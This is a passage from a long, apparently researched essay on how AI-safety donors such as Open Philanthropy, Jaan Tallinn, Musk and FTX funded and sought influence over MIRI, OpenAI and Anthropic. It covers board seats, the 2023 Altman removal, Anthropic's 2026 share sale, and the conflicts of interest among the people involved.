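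A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had received one very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction from a machine learning researcher it regarded as outstanding, though most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. This was an unusual basis for more than doubling a grant, but it fits Open Philanthropy's practice of "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. One respected enthusiast can make a very large success seem more plausible even if the average opinion hardly changes.

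### Buying a place at OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something larger. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, and most of OpenAI's work aimed to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought the money would probably do some good in itself but said the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

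Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to whichever companies might build transformative AI. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably affect the outcome far more than any organisation that only studied the risks. Safety researchers would also need jobs and respect inside such laboratories. Open Philanthropy thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It said it knew too little about Vicarious to be confident, even though Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had led an investment round in the company in 2012.

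Open Philanthropy said that it relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which laboratories mattered most. Two of those advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. The relationships probably helped Karnofsky understand OpenAI better than most donors could, but they also made it harder for him to judge or later oversee it as an outsider would.

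In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Benjamin Hoffman calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had put the total of those other grants at about $7.5 million the previous autumn, well below the size of the grant. Hoffman argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

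The grant mattered more to OpenAI than anyone had reason to expect in March. OpenAI never received most of the $1 billion in funding it had announced, and Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI's nonprofit had raised by 2024. Musk stopped his direct donations within months of the grant, which made the later instalments more important.

Hoffman's point about endorsement still holds. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a sum meant to signal limited approval. It then gave OpenAI 60 times as much and explained that the grant was mainly a way to gain influence. Other donors and young researchers could easily have noticed the amount but missed the explanation.

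### What Karnofsky's seat achieved

Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Karnofsky gave his best-known public answer nearly six years later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and that this had been important. He did not name a decision that would have gone differently without him.

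Karnofsky spent much of his answer defending OpenAI itself. He granted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that if OpenAI had never existed, another company would have done similar work with less interest in the risks. He called the question highly debatable. By then his wife was president of Anthropic, a conflict of interest that 80,000 Hours mentioned when it interviewed him that year.

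OpenAI's largest change during Karnofsky's time on the board was creating its capped-profit company in 2019. He had reportedly disliked the 2017 for-profit plan. The new company's limits on investors may have satisfied him, or he may have lost the argument. Either way, Open Philanthropy's money gave him little bargaining power by then, because Microsoft began investing that year and OpenAI no longer needed another $10 million nearly as much.

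Karnofsky had the opportunity to influence OpenAI for more than four years, but there is little public evidence of how he used it. A director can do useful work that leaves no public trace, such as asking questions or talking management out of a bad idea.

He left the board in the autumn of 2021. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that he cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic with her brother.

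### Helen Toner's place on the board

OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining its board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose launch Open Philanthropy had funded. Loeber concluded from the timing and these connections that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat. Wikipedia's *Helen Toner* states that he invited her to replace him.

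Karnofsky therefore probably chose Toner, or at least proposed her, but that would not make her Open Philanthropy's representative. Loeber thought the seat appeared permanent and called it "bought-and-paid-for". An anonymous commenter on his article replied that the agreement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her on the other directors. The commenter's account fits Karnofsky's own description of a seat "for a few years" better than Loeber's does. Toner's legal duty was to OpenAI's nonprofit, and OpenAI publicly welcomed her knowledge of AI's long-term risks.

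Loeber also pointed to Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018. She and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he said received most of its money from Open Philanthropy. He thought these ties made their votes too predictable. His concern about their independence is reasonable, but the ties aren't evidence that anybody told them how to vote.

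### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman from the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

They could do this partly because the board had shrunk. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had all left earlier that year without being replaced. On the old board of nine, the same four directors would have had to persuade one of those three to reach a majority. Hoffman had been a founding donor, and Zilis had close ties to founding donors.

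The move seems to have started with Sutskever, whose only known connection to Open Philanthropy's grant was that he sat on the same board as Karnofsky. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her about Altman. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she said that a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, led to the decision, rather than any one action.

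Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the issue was trust, not AI safety. The directors' goal, as quoted by Fortune (2023), was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". This weakens the popular story that safety campaigners removed Altman to slow AI down. But directors can't oversee safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them. In Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), Toner describes learning about ChatGPT, OpenAI's most important product, from the internet at about the same time as the public.

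Open Philanthropy had bought a board seat to gain influence over a leading laboratory, but by November 2022 a seat did not guarantee advance notice of a major launch. Karnofsky may have been better informed in 2017 through his planned weekly visits, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit with an office in the same city.

Altman returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but standing by the decision might have left the company with few staff. Toner and McCauley then left the board, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley resigned.

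The crisis is hard to interpret as a test of donor influence. Open Philanthropy's grant put Karnofsky on the board, and he probably helped to put Toner there. Nothing in the published testimony shows that Open Philanthropy requested the dismissal, approved it or knew about it in advance. If the grant contributed to one of the four votes, it had a large effect that nobody planned in 2017. The vote also failed to give the nonprofit lasting control over its chief executive, the kind of influence a board seat was supposed to provide.

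### One funder in a small field

When Karnofsky argued for funding AI safety in 2016, the only private funder of similar size he knew of was Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. Open Philanthropy soon supported many of the field's main organisations, often for several years at a time.

| Year | Recipient | Grant | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.56 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
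| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | Up to £13.4 million | 3 years | Up to £4.5 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.3 million |
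| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million | 2 years | $3.9 million |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11.96 million | 5 years | $2.4 million |

Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year, almost as much as Farquhar forecast the entire field would spend on AI safety in 2017. One funder's decision could therefore easily outweigh everyone else's. However, the comparison overstates Open Philanthropy's share of safety work, because OpenAI spent much of its money on making AI more capable.

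A funder this large can spread its mistakes through a field. If its advisers underrate an approach, researchers who prefer it may struggle to get paid, and students may conclude that it has no future. Grantees also have a reason not to criticise their funder. Open Philanthropy was also the largest financial supporter of 80,000 Hours, which many newcomers to AI safety asked for career advice.

The advisers who judged the research came from the same small circle. Christiano and Amodei helped assess MIRI's papers in 2016, and OpenAI, where they worked, received its grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy tried to limit one conflict of interest by asking MIRI for papers by newer staff, because Christiano might have been involved in some of the older work. Such precautions help with individual grants, but they don't bring in people who disagree with the whole circle.

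Open Philanthropy recognised part of the problem in 2017, when it said it was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's income. It added that it was more comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget than with its share of other AI grantees' budgets. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy usually preferred to give no more than half of an organisation's funding, so that grantees would stay independent and other donors would share the responsibility.

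The limit gives a grantee some protection, since the grantee must also convince other donors that its work is worthwhile. But an organisation that loses half its income still has to dismiss people, so it has good reason to keep its largest donor happy. The limit can also hold back growth. MIRI's $1.25 million a year was meant to cover about half its budget, so to spend $5 million a year under the same rule, it would have needed $2.5 million from other donors. Those donors were scarce in 2017, and Open Philanthropy sometimes had to choose between funding most of a new organisation's budget and leaving it too small to do much.

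By the early 2020s, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and MIRI's anonymous cryptocurrency donor were also making large donations. Groups without such a donor still had fewer potential funders.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and he now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

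## The first investors in Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic the next month. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also bought shares. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Forbes valued Tallinn's stake at $15.6 billion, more than 100 times what he gave away between 2021 and 2024.

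### Why the founders left OpenAI

Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined the siblings, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* attributes the split to disputes over leadership and AI safety. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. The founders say they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment on this for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, so the public account comes mostly from the people who left.

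They had also done much to make OpenAI's systems powerful. Amodei had advanced the large language models that led to ChatGPT. Anthropic's first funding announcement listed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the team's earlier projects, along with work on "scaling laws", which describe how predictably such models improve with more data and computing power. This research gave the team good reason to expect far more capable systems soon, and they knew how to build them.

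Anthropic's founders believed that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so the company would have to build its own. The network had already backed two versions of this idea. DeepMind's founders wanted one careful team to reach AGI first, and OpenAI's donors paid for an alternative to DeepMind. Anthropic was meant to be a more careful alternative to OpenAI.

### The $124 million round

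Anthropic (2021) announced the round on 28 May. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the investors included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and a foundation called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic planned to spend the money on computing-heavy research into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

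Tallinn already knew Amodei through MIRI, and they had talked regularly while Amodei worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, according to a LessWrong discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. Karnofsky was Daniela Amodei's husband, so he probably knew the founders better than any other adviser Moskovitz could have asked, but he also had a personal interest in whether Moskovitz invested.

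CNBC used an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that valued Anthropic at about $461 million at the time, according to NDTV Profit. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* gives $623 million, including the new money, based on the certificates of incorporation that Anthropic filed. Subtracting the new money leaves $498 million, so it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two figures. The $623 million figure is better because it follows from a recorded price of $2.57 a share. At that price, the investors together bought 20 percent of Anthropic.

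Tallinn's share of the $124 million is not public, as Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) noted. Some newspapers, including the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita in *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, have credited him with the whole amount. Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million through his firm Metaplanet over Anthropic's first two rounds.

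### Displacement in practice

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Suppose he pays $45 million for shares that a venture capital firm would otherwise have bought at the same price. Anthropic raises the same amount of cash, but its founders take advice from Tallinn, and any profit on the shares goes to someone who funds AI safety. If nobody else would have bought the shares, his investment gives an AI company $45 million more to spend.

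The policy therefore depends on knowing whether another investor is ready to pay. Tallinn asked Amodei to find competing offers first, so that his own money would replace that of an investor who cared less. A real offer is better evidence than an investor's guess about what the market would do. Even so, Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports instead that Tallinn was among the first people the founders approached.

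Tallinn defended the investment years later in the LessWrong discussion. He wrote that Anthropic would have raised about as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a higher valuation. At $800 million instead of $623 million, for example, the founders would have given up less than 16 percent of the company for the same money. He thought they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in the early strategy. If so, his money did make a difference to Anthropic, but it was also worth more to the founders than the money it replaced. He acknowledged that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

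Tallinn summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving matters most if AI advances quickly. Shares in AI companies should also be worth most in that case, so he would have more to give when he thinks it matters most. But large stakes in private companies are hard to sell, and Tallinn agreed with a reader that the policy "does not work too well" if advanced AI arrives very soon.

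He also wanted access. CzechCrunch reports that he told Äripäev he tried to invest in AI companies simply so that he could be there and talk to the people, and that he had applied the same thinking to DeepMind.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky's group for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something that he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. The risk of signalling approval also worried Tallinn, who discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around that time, but he decided to invest. He later conceded that Wei Dai's refusal pointed to a fair criticism, if one considers what everyone in his position should do and not only the effect of his own investment.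 But he didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

### Proliferation and the board

Tallinn also worried that another strong competitor might make all the laboratories move faster. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", using a word usually applied to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Tallinn did not want a board seat and took only an observer's role. He wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about" on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012 and by then worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left it in 2024.

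The early investors' formal influence then faded, though Tallinn can still call the founders. By July 2026 the only outside investor on the board was Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, according to The Currency's *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley*. Razavi had led Anthropic's third funding round in May 2023. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, its founders kept control through a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports. A separate trust has powers over appointing and removing directors.

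### Bankman-Fried's round

Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the best-known donor in effective altruism. The other investors included two of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX supplied $500 million of this, at more than four times the price per share investors had paid a year earlier.

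On paper, FTX was the kind of investor Tallinn wanted in AI companies. It had a charitable fund for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI. Its shares in Anthropic also carried no votes, as Tallinn pointed out in the LessWrong discussion, so the founders raised a huge sum without giving up any control.

FTX collapsed that November, and investigators found that Bankman-Fried had been spending his customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and Ellison and Singh pleaded guilty. The Anthropic shares went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay the people FTX owed. At the price Anthropic set for its IPO, they would have been worth roughly $37 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*.

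The estate made a profit of about $800 million for FTX's creditors, and it was right not to risk holding the shares for a larger one. But the sale moved Anthropic's largest early stake from a donor who often talked about AI risk to buyers chosen for the price they offered.

Some charities also lost money, because the estate reclaimed grants that FTX's fund had already paid. Charities that could receive donations from Anthropic's staff still remember FTX. Jeff Kaufman, quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, doesn't expect the same thing to happen with those donations, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

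Ordinary investors soon followed. Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023, and Amazon invested after that. According to Forge Global, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund also bought shares in February 2026, in a round that valued the company at $380 billion. Thiel had for years criticized the people whose fears about AI led Tallinn to invest in Anthropic.

### "Plan A failed"

Anthropic did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and neither did the other laboratories Tallinn had funded. He told Semafor the next month that "Plan A failed". By then he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping that his AI investments would steer the technology towards safety. He complained that the companies were worried in private but avoided taking public steps to address it.

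Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, answered that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. In a statement, Anthropic said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate how to make AI development safer. Neither reply addressed whether a pause was a good idea.

The letter was a narrow test of a company's commitment to safety, because one could take safety seriously and still think a six-month pause would achieve little, or that it would lose too much by stopping alone. Tallinn seems to have judged Anthropic on more than the letter, since he still considered it by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen. It could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. It also supported government oversight, and he praised its "constitutional AI", a method that constrains a model with a set of written principles.

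He had come to think that Anthropic and OpenAI were advancing so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. He thought Anthropic was "dealing with dangerous stuff", and he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power a company could use to train a model, including the companies he had invested in.

Tallinn continued to invest, however. He defended the policy on LessWrong well after this interview. By then he was less hopeful about steering the companies from inside and put more weight on the money he could give away.

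### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day but had fallen to $82.79, just below the offer price, by 25 November.

The table shows how the value of a dollar invested in the first round changed. Prices before November 2026 come from Forge Global. The last price was $83 a share, but FTX's $500 million investment could be worth $37 billion at that price only if each old share had been split into ten. The table therefore lists the last price as $830, the equivalent for one old share.

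| Date | Price per old share | Value of the company | Value of $1 from the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $2.57 | $623 million | $1 |
| 2022 to early 2023 | $11.23 | $4.0 billion | $4 |
| March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion | $22 |
| September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion | $55 |
| February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion | $101 |
| May 2026 | $589.01 | $965 billion | $229 |
| November 2026 | $830 | $1.5 trillion | $323 |

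Forbes estimates, according to CzechCrunch, that Tallinn owned about 1.15 percent of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price. This is 260 times the $60 million that Forbes thinks he invested. A dollar invested in the first round had grown to $323, and a dollar invested in the second to about $74. For his overall return to be 260 times, he must have put about three quarters of his money, or around $45 million, into the first round. That would have bought a little over 7 percent of the company. Later rounds would then have diluted his stake to about a sixth of its original size, while the company's value grew more than 2,000-fold.

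All of this depends on Forbes's guesses about what Jaan Tallinn bought and assumes that he sold nothing. His exact stake is undisclosed. According to Mint, CNBC reported only that he might make tens of billions of dollars. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put his whole fortune at €15.5 billion and noted that estimates of the stake differ by billions of euros. The newspaper's 2024 ranking had put his fortune at €474 million.

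People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn had not expected to profit from it. He declined to comment before the sale and has not announced what he will do with the money. Early shareholders have to wait several months before selling, so he can't do much yet. The closest he has come to a commitment is his stated policy of spending the proceeds on AI safety, which doesn't specify how much he will spend or when. At the rate he gave in 2024, $15.6 billion would last about 300 years.

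CzechCrunch says he has given about $150 million so far. This is probably much too low, since the donations he reported for 2021 to 2024 alone add up to nearly as much.

Moskovitz has gone further with at least part of his stake. In 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved Anthropic shares worth $500 million into a nonprofit, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. At the offer price, those shares would have been worth about $7.4 billion if the $500 million was based on the March 2025 share price, or $2.9 billion if it was based on the September 2025 price. The gain belongs to the nonprofit, so the couple can no longer keep it.

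The founders' promises are larger than either man's stake. All seven say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new public benefit fund. Most of this won't happen soon. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If even a small part goes to AI safety, it will exceed everything the early donors gave. Some groups that watch AI companies may then depend on money from people whose wealth came from one of those companies.

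### "Not a safe AI company"

On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement headed "MisAnthropic". The statement declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while quietly dropping earlier commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signatories. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, also signed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute did too, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

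The critics' most serious charge concerns AI that improves itself, which I. J. Good warned about in 1965. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The critics also point out that in February Anthropic removed a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. They accuse it of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

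Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Amodei had replied to a similar list of complaints in October, when Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, asked what the company really stood for. Amodei listed decisions that had required sacrifices, including supporting a California AI safety law, delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and promising the 5 percent of its shares. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other pressures had forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions. He added that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough, which is close to what Tallinn said in 2023.

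In September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that advanced AI could pose existential risks. It also disclosed that it had stopped training its next generation of models for more than a month over security concerns, even though it had already withdrawn its promise to pause. But Anthropic has much stronger reasons to keep going than it had in 2021, when it expected to concentrate on research. It has signed contracts worth about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year, and it has to sell a great deal of AI to pay for them.

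## How the donors were connected and what they asked of the labs

The table compares what the main donors asked for with what they got. Where an entry is "none reported", the donor may still have asked for something in private.

| Donor and recipient | Form of money | Safeguard sought | Safeguard obtained | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel to the Singularity Institute, from 2006 | Gifts | None reported | A place on its board of advisers | He had stopped giving by about the end of 2014 |
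| Thiel's Founders Fund to DeepMind, 2010 | Shares | None reported | None reported | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 |
| Musk to DeepMind | Shares ($5 million) | A chance to watch its progress | Contact with its founders | He sold his shares in 2014 and helped start a competitor |
| Tallinn to DeepMind | Shares (about 1 percent) | Access to the people building AGI | A board seat on behalf of investors | Google's purchase ended his rights as an owner |
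| Musk to the Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Gift ($10 million) | Spending on safety research only, with a yearly limit | Both | The institute funded 37 projects |
| Musk to OpenAI, from 2015 | Gifts (under $45 million) | A nonprofit that would keep AGI from any one company; later, control for himself | The nonprofit and a board seat, but not control | He left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 |
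| Hoffman to DeepMind | Pledge ($1 billion) | Independence from Google | None | Google called off the talks by April 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017 | Grant ($30 million) | A board seat and a part in overseeing safety work | The seat; its effect on safety work is unclear | Karnofsky left in 2021, and Toner, who followed him, left after the 2023 crisis |
| Tallinn to Anthropic, 2021 | Shares | A director who shared his worries | Muehlhauser joined the board, with Tallinn as an observer | Muehlhauser left in 2024 |
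| Bankman-Fried to Anthropic, 2022 | Shares ($500 million) | None reported | None; the shares had no votes | FTX's bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 |

The strictest condition in any of these cases was DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google about who would control AGI. It isn't in the table because DeepMind's founders asked for it themselves when they sold the company.

### Five aims

Musk and Tallinn bought small stakes in DeepMind partly to watch it. The stakes were cheap and let both men get to know the company well, but gave them no way to act on what they learned.

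Open Philanthropy and Tallinn also wanted to restrain the labs they funded, or at least to have someone on the board who would argue for caution. Musk and Hoffman cared more about preventing any one company from owning AGI. These aims conflict, because a board can more easily ask for a delay when no competitor is close, but the most direct way to stop one company from owning AGI is to fund a competitor.

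Most of the donors also paid for safety research, and they usually got the research they asked for, whether or not it was useful. Thiel mainly wanted AGI to arrive sooner. He needed no safeguard for that, because a company trying to build AGI would spend his money on building it anyway.

Some donors had different aims for different payments, so the five aims are better for classifying payments than donors. Musk bought shares in DeepMind to monitor it, funded safety research in January 2015, backed its competitor OpenAI that December, and asked for control of OpenAI in 2017. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Vicarious before they funded any safety research.

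It is also hard to be sure what the donors wanted, because many of them explained themselves years later, in interviews or in court. The OpenAI emails, though selective, are better evidence, since people wrote them while making the decisions.

### Friends, housemates and colleagues

Several people worked for a funder, a research institute and an AI company at different times, and sometimes for two of them at once.

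| Person | Funder | Research or policy institute | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Led Open Philanthropy | – | OpenAI's board; now works at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Advised Open Philanthropy | – | OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Advised Open Philanthropy | Founded the Alignment Research Center | OpenAI |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | Ran MIRI | Anthropic's board |
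| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | OpenAI's board |
| Jason Matheny | – | Future of Humanity Institute; runs RAND | Trustee of Anthropic's trust |

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) adds that Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner and each led its safety team for a time. Matheny's case comes from a hostile essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025). In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, an American policy research organisation, $10.5 million for Matheny to spend on AI governance as he saw fit. That year he also became a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but stepped down within months to avoid conflicts of interest.

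Many of these people were also close in private life. Karnofsky at various times shared a house with Amodei, Christiano and Nick Beckstead, all of whom advised him on grants, and he married Amodei's sister Daniela. His case was extreme, but close personal ties were common in the effective altruism movement. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes effective altruists sharing houses, meeting informally and at annual conferences, and talking on blogs and forums. Donors and their critics also argued in public on LessWrong, where Tallinn defended his Anthropic investment.

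Conferences brought in people from outside the circle. Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and the Puerto Rico meeting brought MIRI's staff together with leading AI researchers. Landau-Taylor reports that from 2015 the heads of AI labs spoke and recruited at EA Global, a series of effective altruist conferences. Their presence became controversial after 2022, when prominent people in the movement began to criticise the labs publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take the danger of AI seriously, and that the people they supported found jobs in labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

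Campos and Schiff give a fairly innocent reason for funders to rely on people they knew. The field began with no degree courses, no specialised credentials and hardly anyone with a record of success, so grantmakers had few of the usual ways to tell good researchers from bad ones. Knowing someone personally was a reasonable substitute, but it favours people who live in the right city. It also makes rules awkward to enforce, since a funder who thinks a lab has broken a promise may have to say so to a friend or relative.

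Landau-Taylor goes further and writes that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's household oversaw billions of dollars in donations, including nearly all the money for effective altruist organisations, and separately controls Anthropic. The marriage was a conflict of interest, but the claim overstates the couple's power. The donations came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy nine months before the essay appeared, and Daniela Amodei is one of seven founders who control Anthropic together. Landau-Taylor also suggests that Toner may have started the attempt to remove Altman, but she later testified that Ilya Sutskever contacted her first.

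### Where the donors disagreed

Thiel feared a world government more than he feared AI. Musk most feared that one man or company would own AGI, and he suspected first Larry Page and then Hassabis. The effective altruists worried more about an AI that nobody could correct, whoever owned it.

Despite their different fears, Thiel, Musk and Hoffman all backed OpenAI in 2015, when it was a new nonprofit that planned to build AGI, compete with Google and share the benefits. It didn't yet have to choose between those plans. Two years later it needed much more money, and Musk and his co-founders fell out over who should control the company that would raise it.

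The effective altruists also disagreed among themselves about how hard the technical problem was. Campos and Schiff write that power shifted in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI towards Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei. MIRI's circle thought that making AI safe was extremely difficult and that AI's abilities would at some point jump suddenly. The newer group expected gradual progress and thought the problem could probably be solved.

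Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden affects what a donor should fund. If progress is gradual, today's systems resemble the dangerous ones that will follow, so researchers learn a lot by working inside a leading lab. Some people who expect gradual progress now hope that language models will eventually do much of the safety research. If progress comes in a sudden jump, studying today's systems may teach researchers little about what follows, and a lab mostly brings the jump closer. People who expect a jump tend to favour theoretical research beforehand, or a pause. Open Philanthropy funded both MIRI and OpenAI, and Tallinn has funded MIRI and invested in Anthropic, so neither donor backed only one approach.

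Effective altruists also disagreed about whether AI deserved so much money. An Open Philanthropy researcher told Taillandier and her co-authors that there was "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who had become more interested in existential risk, and other members. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, had reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty.

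The donors disagreed about government too. Tallinn came to want legal limits on the computing power used to train AI. Thiel thought global control over computing power would be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that publicity would lead governments to regulate too early.

### What outside scholars found

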